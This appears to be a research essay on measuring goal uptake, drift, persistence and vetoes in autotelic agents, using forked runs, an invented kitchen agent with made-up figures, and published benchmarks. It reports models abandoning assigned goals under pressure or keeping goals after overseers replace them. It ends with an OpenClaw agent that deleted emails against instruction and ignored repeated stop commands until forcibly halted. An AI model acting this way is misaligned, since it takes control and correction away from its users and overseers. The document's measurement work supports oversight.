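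Adding up the moving-window distances gives what *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls path length, as opposed to magnitude, which is the distance from start to end. A long path with a small magnitude means that the agent drifted away and then returned close to where it started. Sampling noise also adds to the path length, so even an unchanged agent will appear to have drifted.

It's probably best to report both a fixed reference and a moving one, and to add a human-written set of goals if someone is willing to justify its proportions.

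### Forking a run

None of these references shows why an agent moved, but copies of the same run can.

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life, and lamented that nobody could perform the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews how biologists have since performed it on a small scale. In one experiment, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have been evolving since 1988, and researchers freeze samples of each population every 500 generations. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* almost never does. Blount and others restarted that population from 16 points in its frozen record, thousands of times in all. The ability re-evolved only in replays from generation 20,000 or later, so some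 earlier change must have made it more likely.

Wagenaar and Adami (2004) ran similar experiments on digital organisms in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*. They evolved clones of the same populations in new environments to separate the effects of chance, history and adaptation. The populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment no longer rewarded.

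Ecoffet and colleagues drew on both traditions when they proposed forking an open-ended search. They would run the search for a fixed period, split it into copies with different random seeds, and see how far the copies diverged. This measures the effect of chance, without any intervention. Altering some of the copies would make the experiment closer to what Ferguson and Lalejini call an engineered replay, for which they strongly recommend running unaltered replays as a baseline. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an earlier digital example, in which researchers saved every genotype at regular intervals, then let host organisms evolve again while controlling which parasites they faced.

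For an autotelic agent, the procedure would go like this.

1. Save a complete checkpoint. It has to contain everything the next episode depends on, including the policy's weights, the optimiser's state, stored episodes, the goal memory, the success estimates behind the selection rule, the prompts, and the exact version of each language model. An agent restored without its goal memory is a different agent.
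2. Start several copies from the checkpoint, each with its own random seed, and assign them to conditions by lot.
3. Intervene in some of them, and leave the others alone as control branches.
4. Run all the branches for the same number of episodes, with the same logging.
5. Compute the same outcome over the same window in every branch, and compare.

The outcome $Y$ can be any number that comes out of a branch's log, such as tidying's share of practised goals. With $m$ treated branches and $n$ control branches, the estimated effect of the intervention is the treated average minus the control average:

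$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Y_i^{\text{treated}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j^{\text{control}}$$

The *E. coli* experiment shows why one branch of each kind isn't enough. In the population that evolved to eat citrate, an older type that couldn't eat it survived alongside the citrate-eaters for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, tested the natural explanation that the citrate-eaters had evolved into better competitors. They restarted twenty copies from a sample frozen less than 500 generations before the extinction, and the older type survived in all twenty. They concluded that a rare accident in the experimental conditions had probably caused the extinction. If an agent stopped frying the week after its owner complained about the smell, we would be just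 as tempted to assume that the complaint was the cause.

Sheth and colleagues object to this whole approach because a small change in an open-ended system sets off cascades that obscure what caused what. By the end of a branch, the original request may be buried under thousands of later goals. A fork solves part of this problem. If there are enough branches to average out chance, the average difference between conditions is still due to the intervention. A fork doesn't show how the intervention led to that difference, and the record of parent goals is the best available help for tracing it.

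Each fork also needs its own controls, because the effect of a small change can depend on when it is made. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied neural networks partway through training, changed one copy very slightly, and trained both with identical randomness. Altering a single weight reliably sent the copies towards different solutions early in training, but no longer did so later on. The study measured weights and internal activity in ordinary networks, not goals, but an agent that trains a network could well behave similarly. The spread among control branches from a fork at episode 5,000 may therefore be a poor estimate of the spread at episode 50,000.

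### The kitchen agent at the fork

In an experiment with made-up figures, the owner of the invented kitchen agent saves a checkpoint at episode 50,000 and starts ten branches from it, five treated and five control, which run to episode 100,000. Asking for easy tidying did little before, so the owner tells the generator in the treated branches to propose harder tidying goals, such as sorting the cutlery by size, and leaves the instruction in place. The owner then groups the goals practised over the last 10,000 episodes into twenty families and compares the treated branches with the controls.

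By then the control branches differ from one another by 0.05 on average in total variation distance, and by 0.08 at most. Sampling alone would produce about 0.025, so they have diverged, though not by much. One treated branch is 0.12 from the controls on average and 0.10 from the nearest, which puts it outside the range that chance produced among the controls.

The controls have also moved 0.30 from the mix of goals just before the fork. An owner with only a treated branch would have seen a large change after giving the instruction and probably attributed it to the instruction, even though most of it would have happened anyway.

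The distance of 0.12 doesn't show the direction of the change, so it could mean more tidying or more of something nobody asked for. Tidying's share of practice distinguishes the two. It is 7%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 9% in the control branches, and 15%, 16%, 17%, 18% and 19% in the treated ones. The averages are 8% and 17%, so the estimated effect is an increase of nine percentage points.

### How many branches, and at what cost

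A single treated branch outside the controls' range is weak evidence that the instruction had an effect. If the instruction had done nothing, the treated branch and the five controls would be interchangeable, and each of the six would have a one-in-six chance of being the furthest out. Five treated branches that all score above, or all score below, the five controls are much stronger evidence. There are 252 ways to divide ten branches into two groups of five, and only two of them completely separate the high values from the low ones, so the probability of such a split by chance is 2/252, or about 0.8%. With three branches per condition it would be 2/20, or 10%, so this test needs at least four per condition to get below the customary 5%.

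Five branches are enough to detect only large effects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) reports that bootstrap confidence intervals, a common type, became reliable only with more than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. That paper compared many algorithms across many environments, which is harder than testing whether one instruction worked, but its result is still a reason not to put a bootstrap interval around five branches.

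The number of branches an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between branches. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives the calculations for reinforcement learning and explains how they go wrong when the data break a test's assumptions. For a standard t-test at the 5% level, five branches per condition give an 80% chance of detecting an effect about twice the standard deviation between branches. The kitchen agent's control branches have a standard deviation of one percentage point, so a nine-point difference is easy to detect. Detecting the one-point rise that the owner got from asking for easy tidying would take about 17 branches per condition.

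More branches don't make up for having only one parent run. All ten kitchen branches share the same first 50,000 episodes, so the result describes only that agent at that checkpoint. To draw conclusions about kitchen agents in general, the owner would have to fork several separately trained agents. With a fixed budget, I'd guess that two or three parents with fewer branches each are often better than one parent with many, provided the analysis compares treated and control branches within each parent before combining the results.

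The kitchen experiment takes 550,000 episodes, 50,000 before the fork and 500,000 after it. Ten separate runs of 100,000 episodes would have taken a million. Several interventions can share one set of controls, so testing three of them takes twenty branches instead of thirty, but a set of controls that is unusual by chance then distorts all three results. Shortening the branches also saves episodes, but short branches can't show whether an effect lasts.

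Forking at many checkpoints takes far more computation. Ferguson and Lalejini evolved small programs to solve a simple problem, then replayed three successful populations 100 times from every generation, for a total of more than 36,000 replays. In one population, the chance of eventually finding a perfect solution rose from 1% to 40% in a single generation while the best program's score stayed the same. An agent's response to requests might change just as abruptly without any change in its scores. To save computation, Ferguson and Lalejini suggest forking at widely spaced points, then filling in wherever the results change sharply, though this can miss a change that soon reverses. They also suggest rerunning a population from its original seed with fuller logging, instead of storing everything the first time. Relying on reruns is risky for an agent that depends on a commercial language model,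 which may not give the same answers twice.

### When a run is too expensive to fork

Some runs will be too large to copy even once. Researchers in medicine and public policy often face the same problem, and two of their study designs seem like they could work here, though neither has an established record with autotelic agents.

In a staggered design, the experimenter introduces several interventions at different times, in random order. The kitchen agent's owner might request harder tidying goals at episode 60,000, bread at 70,000 and salads at 80,000. If each family's share of practice rises soon after its own request and not before, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Families not yet requested serve as controls, but only rough ones, because the shares add up to one and a rise in tidying lowers bread's share even if nothing else has changed. Counting episodes per family has the same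 problem, since the total number of episodes is fixed too. Skills also carry over between families. Three requests have only six possible orders, so a convincing result needs more requests.

An interrupted time series needs only one intervention and a long log on either side of it. The experimenter fits a line to the outcome before the intervention at time $t_0$, and asks whether the level or the slope changes afterwards:

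$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$D_t$ is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. $\beta_1$ is the trend already under way, $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. The old trend, extended forwards, replaces the control branches. This assumes that the trend would have continued without the intervention. That is a strong assumption for a learning agent, which may master frying and stop choosing it on the same day as the request. Neighbouring windows also tend to resemble each other, so ordinary error bars are too narrow.

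An easy check is to fit the same model at a few dozen dates when nobody intervened. If several of those dates show jumps as large as the one at the actual request, the agent's mix of goals would probably have changed anyway. Another check is to withdraw the request and later repeat it, although an agent that has stored the requested goals in memory may not return to its old mix in between.

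## Testing whether the agent takes up, keeps and gives up goals that people set

Forked branches can show that a request changed an agent's goals, but goals can change in several ways. One agent might start inventing variations on a goal its owner set, while another might complete the goal whenever the owner assigns it but never return to it on its own. Five quantities, which draw on research into chat assistants, language models and neural networks, help to tell such cases apart.

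### Five quantities for an injected goal

To inject a goal, a person substitutes it for the agent's own choice in a fixed share of episodes, called the dose. Everything else runs as usual. The agent attempts the goal, the success detector checks whether the attempt succeeded, and the goal enters memory if it did. The injections stop after a set number of episodes. Control branches run in parallel with a dose of zero.

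| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Uptake | The goal family's share of the agent's own proposals, minus its share in the control branches |
| Delay | Episodes from the first injection until uptake reaches half its final level |
| Competence | Success rate when the experimenter assigns the goal in separate test episodes |
| Half-life | Episodes from the last injection until uptake has fallen by half |
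| Side effects | Changes in other goal families beyond those needed to make room |

The measure of uptake should count only goals the agent proposes itself, because including the injected goals raises it automatically. Suppose 1% of an agent's own proposals are about laying the table, and a person injects table-laying into 10% of episodes. Table-laying then makes up 10.9% of all goals, even if the agent's own proposals haven't changed.

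Some cases need a counting rule before the run starts. An agent that samples old goals from memory, as LMA3 does in its start-up phase, will sometimes sample an injected goal again. Such a repeat counts as practice but not as a new proposal. Goals that build on the injected one, such as "lay the table and serve soup", are harder to classify. I would count them as uptake but report exact copies separately, because a generator that only repeats the owner's wording has responded less than one that extends the idea.

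The closest published measure of delay comes from customer service. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers who change their request partway through a conversation with an airline, a shop or a bank. It counts how many turns after the change the assistant acknowledges the new goal, makes a relevant tool call and achieves the goal. If the customer changes the request at turn 10 and these events come at turns 12, 13 and 15, the delays are 2, 3 and 5. For an autotelic agent, the equivalent events are first proposing the new goal, first attempting it and first achieving it.

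An assistant's quick acknowledgement of a new goal is weak evidence that it will act on that goal correctly. On the benchmark's new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%. To count as recovering, an assistant only had to acknowledge the new goal and not hand the customer to a human. Claude scored higher than GPT-4o, 69.9% to 59.5%, on an overall measure that gives most weight to correct actions.

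The first proposal is also a poor marker if the agent already proposes the goal occasionally. If table-laying makes up 1% of proposals, it will typically appear within about a hundred episodes without any injection. Measuring the delay until uptake reaches half its final level avoids this problem. Rana and colleagues set the delay to infinity when an event never happens, and some branches will never respond, so the median delay is more useful than the mean.

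### The kitchen agent at four doses

The owner of the invented kitchen agent wants it to lay the table. The owner starts five branches from one checkpoint at each of four injection doses, and continues the injections for 1,000 episodes. Each branch's generator then writes 2,000 proposals, none of which the agent practises, and the owner counts how many are about laying the table. All the figures are made up.

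| Dose | Table-laying as a share of the agent's own proposals | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0 points |
| 2% | 2% | 1 point |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 6% | 5 points |

These points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5, so each extra percentage point of injected goals added half a percentage point to their share of the agent's own proposals. Real results would scatter around the line and probably flatten at high doses. The slope depends on how long the injections last, so two agents' slopes are comparable only if both agents received injections for the same number of episodes.

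If the owner had also counted the injected goals, the slope would have been about 1.4. Worse, an agent whose own proposals never changed would have had a slope of 0.99 by that count, nearly twice the true slope of the agent that responded.

After the injections stop, the simplest model of what remains is exponential decay. If $E_0$ is the uptake at that moment and $h$ is the half-life, the uptake after $t$ more episodes is

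$$E(t) = E_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

At the highest dose, the excess of 5 points falls to 2.5 after 4,000 episodes, so $h = 4{,}000$. After 8,000 episodes it should be 1.25 points, which puts table-laying at 2.25% of proposals if the controls are still at 1%. The whole curve sums to $E_0 h / \ln 2$, or about 290 extra proposals over the life of the effect, which is nearly three for each of the 100 goals the owner injected.

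Two measurements can't show whether the decay is exponential. An agent that keeps injected goals in memory might drop quickly from 5 points to 2 and then stay there, in which case a half-life of 4,000 episodes would wrongly predict that the effect disappears. Measuring at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 episodes would reveal a plateau, but the control branches have to run just as long.

A goal may have a short half-life because the agent has mastered it rather than because the agent is hard to steer. The kitchen agent selects goals by learning progress, so once it can lay a table reliably, it will mostly stop practising, even if its generator keeps proposing the goal. Computing separate half-lives for proposed and practised goals shows whether the goal is disappearing from what the generator proposes or only from what the agent practises. The competence score shows whether mastery is a plausible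 reason.

### Measuring side effects

If table-laying's share of the agent's goals rises by five percentage points, the combined share of the other goal families must fall by five. The owner may accept a small drop in every other family but object strongly if the agent stops washing up.

The most developed way to separate the requested change from everything else comes from text rewriting. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, describe each text by four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The original text is a point $\mathbf{z}_0$ in this space, the user's target is $\mathbf{z}^*$, and the model's rewrite lands at $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$. Their steerability metric is the average distance by which the model misses:

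$$\text{steerability} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}^* \rVert_2\,\big]$$

Despite its name, this metric measures error, so lower is better. The average covers starting points and targets spread evenly through the space, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" count as much as common ones.

Chang and colleagues then split each miss in two. If $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0$ is the requested movement and $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}}$ is the miss, then

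$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{r}|}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\left\lVert \mathbf{e} - \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r} \right\rVert}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or fell short in the requested direction, as a fraction of the movement requested. Orthogonality measures side effects, as the model's movement at right angles to the requested direction divided by its total movement.

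On 2,048 rewriting requests, the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. The 70B model had the lowest median orthogonality of any model on a single attempt, but it was still 0.718. Its error was also higher on requests that went against the usual correlations. For example, it was 0.535 when a user wanted a text that was harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 when difficulty and formality were to move in the same direction.

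Better prompts improved calibration but did little about side effects. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best helped, but doubling the number of attempts cut the median error by at most 0.031 each time. Chang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a simpler, two-dimensional version of the task, using the error as a penalty. Its mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while orthogonality rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160.

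Before this training, the model just copied the original text in 13% of cases. Copying is an easy way to avoid side effects, and an autotelic agent could also avoid them by ignoring every injected goal, so a side-effect score should be reported with a score for whether the agent takes up the goals.

The same split works for goal distributions if each family's share is treated as one dimension. Suppose the control branches propose 1% table-laying and 33% each of soup, baking and frying, and the owner's target is 10% table-laying and 30% each of the other three. The treated branches propose 6% table-laying, 33% soup, 33% baking and 28% frying. Miscalibration is 0.44 because the agent moved just over half as far as requested in the target direction. Orthogonality is 0.58 because only frying's share fell to offset the increase in table-laying. If the other three shares had fallen equally, miscalibration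 would still be 0.44 but orthogonality would be zero.

The method needs some adjustment for learning agents. The kitchen agent's goals would have changed even without steering, unlike a text, which stays the same until the model rewrites it, so $\mathbf{z}_0$ has to be the mix of goals in the control branches at the same moment. Shares of goals must also add up to one, whereas the four properties of a text can vary independently, at least in principle. The owner therefore has to choose which goals' shares should shrink, even if the choice is to shrink them all equally. Chang and colleagues test single requests with no later training, so their metric can't replace the half-life.

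### When an injection backfires

A good average can hide cases in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered chat models by adding vectors to their internal activations. They measured steerability with the slope described earlier, calculated over seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. In several of their 40 datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half the inputs.

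Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, turns this into a simple measure of reliability. If $\Delta m(x)$ is the change in the model's preference for the desired answer on input $x$ when the vector is switched on, the measure is

$$P(\Delta m(x) < 0)$$

which is the fraction of inputs on which steering did the opposite of what it should.

Both measures also apply to injected goals. The slope becomes the dose-response slope calculated for the kitchen agent, and the fraction becomes the share of injected goals with negative uptake. An owner who injects twenty different goals, one per set of branches, might find an average slope of 0.5, with slopes around 0.8 for fifteen goals and around −0.4 for the other five.

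A negative slope can have more ordinary causes than resistance to the injected goal. For example, if the generator's instructions ask for goals that are not yet in memory, injecting a goal adds it to memory and so makes the generator less likely to propose it again.

Noise is a bigger problem for goals than for steering vectors. Braun could run the same input with and without the vector, so any difference came from the vector. Two branches of a learning agent also differ by chance, so even if injecting goals had no effect, about half the goals would appear to move the wrong way. A figure near 50% from single pairs of branches would therefore be almost uninformative. The owner would need several branches per goal, and should count a goal as moving the wrong way only if the treated branches fall clearly below the controls.

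Tan and colleagues also tested negative strengths, which have no equivalent for injected goals. Vetoes should have their own slope, even though they may look like negative injections, because an agent could respond well to injections and badly to vetoes.

They also found that how well a vector worked often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels in the data used to make the vector. Whether an agent takes up a goal could also depend on irrelevant details. If it takes up "lay the table" but not "set out plates and cutlery", the generator is probably responding to the wording rather than the goal. Injecting each goal in several wordings would test for this.

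### Feedback that the agent doesn't store

The half-life can depend heavily on a detail of the software. The language-model agent that Nachkov and colleagues built lost its users' feedback after a single run. Its short-term memory holds all the messages from the current run and empties before the next one. Its long-term memory is a file that the agent writes to when it decides to, and the agent never copied the users' advice there.

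The same gap affected tasks that didn't involve users. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and then proposed it again. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged the agent to store each task with the action taken and the outcome. They observed one small model, Qwen3-4B, and give no counts, so the study shows that feedback can be lost this way but not how often.

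*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) names two ways an agent can lose track of a goal. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the model later receives, as in the case Nachkov and colleagues describe. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the text, but the model no longer connects it with the thing it refers to. The kitchen agent would show binding drift if its memory still contained "keep the blue bowl for guests" but it no longer connected that instruction with the bowl on the shelf.

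A request's effect on an agent may fade because the agent didn't store the request or because of how it uses what it remembers. To find out which, an experimenter can fork the run and write the request into long-term memory by hand in half of the branches. If the effect then lasts in those branches, the only problem was storage, and a few lines of code might fix it. If the effect still fades, the cause is how the agent uses its memory. If the agent trains a network, a request can also last without any stored text, because practice changes the weights.

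### Unwilling or unable

An agent may fail to take up a goal because its goal-choosing process doesn't select it or because its policy can't learn it. We can call the first cause unwillingness, without implying anything about feelings. The two causes are easy to confuse in an agent that selects goals by learning progress, because it makes no progress on a goal it can't learn and soon stops practicing it.

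To separate them, the experimenter removes the agent's choice of goal by copying the agent and assigning the copy the goal in every episode for a fixed budget. A fresh agent with the same design, but newly initialised weights and an empty memory, gets the same practice. Both are used only for measurement, and the main run continues without them.

| Agent proposes the goal unprompted | Agent learns it when assigned | Fresh copy learns it | Likely explanation |
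|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Unwilling: the generator or selection rule passes over it |
| No | No | Yes | Unable, which may also be why it isn't proposed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Willing but unable |
| Either | No | No | The goal is too hard for the budget, or the success detector misses it |

For instance, the kitchen agent may never take up napkin-folding. If 500 assigned episodes then bring it to a 10% success rate, while the same number brings a fresh copy to 60%, something about the agent's long training has made it worse at learning this skill.

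*AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as a network's inability to improve with further training as effectively as a freshly initialised one. An agent that trains a neural network for months can lose plasticity in this sense, but LMA3 can't, because its policy is a dictionary of action sequences.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the best recent evidence on language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle over and over. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and recorded how quickly the copy's errors fell. They then discarded the copy and continued the main run. An experimenter could test a learning agent the same way, with an injected goal in place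 of Vietnamese.

All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the point at which the decline began, measured in blocks of 5 billion training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), for a model with $P$ parameters:

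$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

For a model with a billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That figure extrapolates to a model three times the size of the largest one tested. The effect was also small enough that differences between languages could obscure it, and larger models learned Vietnamese faster for many cycles before the trend reversed. Plasticity loss may therefore explain poor uptake, but the experimenter would need to test for it.

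Researchers disagree somewhat about how much plasticity loss depends on sudden changes in training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that networks lost much less plasticity when one task gradually blended into the next. The tasks were artificial, such as learning random labels for images. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still saw a decline when they mixed all eight languages together from the start, with no changes during training, though it set in later for at least one model. The two results are compatible if abrupt changes speed up a loss that long training causes anyway. One way Liu and Mou softened a transition was to gradually replace the old task's data with the new task's. An owner who raises the dose of an injected goal in small steps would be doing much the same thing.

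For a single injected goal, it seems simplest to train the copy and see how well it learns. Checking the network for signs of damage, such as inactive units or large weights, would take less compute. However, *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports that the common indicators correlate poorly with how well a network later learns, and none of those that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked tracked the decline consistently. *Local Redundancy* proposes an indicator that does better.

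The fresh copy is an imperfect comparison because it starts without any skills, while the old agent already knows how to fetch and carry and so should learn napkin-folding faster. If they learn at the same rate, the old agent may already have lost some plasticity. It would help to also test an earlier checkpoint of the same agent. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues similarly measured each model against its own performance after the first cycle.

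### Holding an assigned goal under pressure

The best-known measurements of goal drift come from agents given a goal in their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede everything else, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so every purchase showed which one the model was following.

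In some runs, news articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. In others, the system prompt told the model to pursue the other goal temporarily and return to its main goal once the fund had met a target. Some runs combined the two.

Their first score compares purchases with a baseline run that had no such pressure or detour. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of the available budget that the model put into stocks matching its assigned goal, with subscript $b$ for the baseline run and $e$ for the run under evaluation:

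$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

A model that puts 80% of its budget into matching stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The second score covers failure to sell. If $\psi$ is the fraction of the final portfolio still in stocks that suited the temporary goal, then

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure, and those told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the model's only one, reduced drift significantly in every case, but it was less effective after models had pursued a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps with a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a drift score above zero for actions in 240 such runs, though it sometimes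 failed to sell a few old holdings.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. An autotelic agent could easily behave in a similar way. If its owner replaces soup with salad, the agent might propose plenty of salads but keep making soup because the old goals are still in its memory. A replacement test therefore has to measure how much less the agent pursues the old goal, as well as how much more it pursues the new one.

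Arike and colleagues also looked for causes of the drift. The models drifted much less when the context was filled with repeated text that put the instructions just as far back, and more when it was filled with many examples of the model giving meaningless replies. The researchers conclude that the models were mainly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

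Their scores need changing before anyone uses them to measure half-lives. The action score covers the whole evaluation period, so an early lapse still counts after the model has recovered. They also set negative values to zero in each run before averaging, so random variation alone can produce a positive score. For the kitchen agent, I would score separate time windows and keep the negative values.

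These results are now history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, published in March 2026, Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a score that reflects only the current portfolio, so that a model could return to zero:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

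$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that match the assigned goal, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that oppose it. The newer models showed essentially no drift during 30 steps of pressure.

Newer models were less robust when they took over from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run a fund for 30 steps and drift from its goal, then gave its transcript to a newer model as if it were that model's own history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Some reasoning models recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Most of the models recovered well in a second setting, a hospital emergency room where the model had to rank patients by insurance status, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

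An autotelic agent's goal generator reads a record of past episodes and goals before proposing each new goal, so early bad goals can shape later proposals even if the underlying model is sound. If a provider replaces that model halfway through a run, the new model inherits the old one's record. An experimenter can test for the record's influence by giving the same generator two different goal histories and comparing its proposals.

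Later work in 2026 has moved towards keeping agents on course. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to watch an agent during search tasks and intervene when it strayed from the task. They restarted the agent from the same point several times, with and without each intervention, and compared the final scores to learn which interventions helped. The trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task, compared with 1.84 points for an untrained one. This is good evidence that small, well-timed corrections work. However, the agent's weights never changed and the study measured task success, so the result doesn't show whether a learning agent would retain the correction.

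### Holding a goal after people replace it

Menon and colleagues also ran a test in which the model should give up its goal. A model maximised profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

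The researchers counted a model as having switched goals if its average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8 over the last ten steps. Drift that high passes this test but would be a severe failure in the pressure test. Qwen3-235B kept its original goal under pressure but also kept it after the goal had changed, so the pressure test alone would have made it look entirely reliable.

Most tests cover either keeping a goal or changing it, but not both. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, measure whether an agent keeps working until an external check confirms that it has produced the requested number of items, so persistence always counts in its favour. Rana and colleagues test only changes that the customer wants. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators have no general criterion for goal drift, and that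 distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after receiving new intelligence, is still an open challenge.

The two cases differ in who wants the change, and the experimenter has to settle that before the test. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. The Gemini models mostly followed the user. The researchers scored this as a failure to follow the system prompt, which is reasonable for an investment fund with a fixed mandate. If the user had owned the fund, the same behaviour would have been correct.

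For an autotelic agent, the experimenter can run both tests from the same checkpoint. In the replacement branches, the kitchen agent's owner uses the generator's instructions to withdraw soup and ask for salads. In the pressure branches, the owner says nothing, but a cookbook that the agent reads during its episodes recommends salads over soup in the same words. A branch counts as switched if the agent itself starts proposing salads more often than soup within 2,000 episodes. A separate test is needed to check whether a stranger could pose as the owner.

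Suppose the agent switches goals in 18 of 20 replacement branches and 7 of 20 pressure branches. It then follows its owner 90% of the time and the cookbook 35% of the time, a difference of 55 percentage points. The difference would be zero for an agent that never changes its goals, which would score 0% on both, and for one that follows any suggestion, which would score 100% on both. The owner still needs to see both rates, because agents that behave differently can have the same difference. An agent with rates of 100% and 45% has the same difference as one with 55% and 0%, but the first would often follow a cookbook, and the second would ignore its owner nearly half the time.

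## Testing whether a vetoed goal stays away

Someone who objects to one of an agent's goals can stop the current attempt, ban the goal, or make the agent choose it less often. Only the ban is strictly a veto, and each intervention needs its own test of success.

| Intervention | Example in the invented kitchen | It has worked if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Leave that potato alone", sent mid-episode | The agent takes no further steps towards the goal |
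| Ban | "Never put food in the bin" | No goal with that meaning comes back, under another name or as part of another goal |
| Lower weight | The owner cuts the goal's selection weight to a quarter | The goal's share of practice falls to the intended level and stays there |

The intended level follows from the weights. If a goal family has a share $p$ of practice and the owner multiplies its weight by $w$, its share should become

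$$p' = \frac{wp}{1 - p + wp}$$

Cutting a goal family's weight to a quarter should therefore reduce its share from 8% to about 2.1%. That reduction would be enough if the aim were to lower the family's weight, but not if it were to ban the family.

Lowering a goal's weight can also stop working over time in an agent that selects goals by learning progress, because the selection rule again selects goals the agent is forgetting. MAGELLAN makes some of its choices at random, so the owner has to change the odds for those choices too.

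### Stopping an attempt

Time to stop is the number of actions between the message and the agent's last action towards the goal. In some attempts the agent will never stop, so the experimenter should report the share of attempts in which it stopped as well as the median time. It also matters whether the agent stopped on request or someone switched it off.

In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, including a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue told the agent to stop, in different words each time, but it kept issuing commands. Yue then ran to the computer that hosted it. The record therefore shows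 that the agent did not stop on request in about two minutes and had to be forced to stop.

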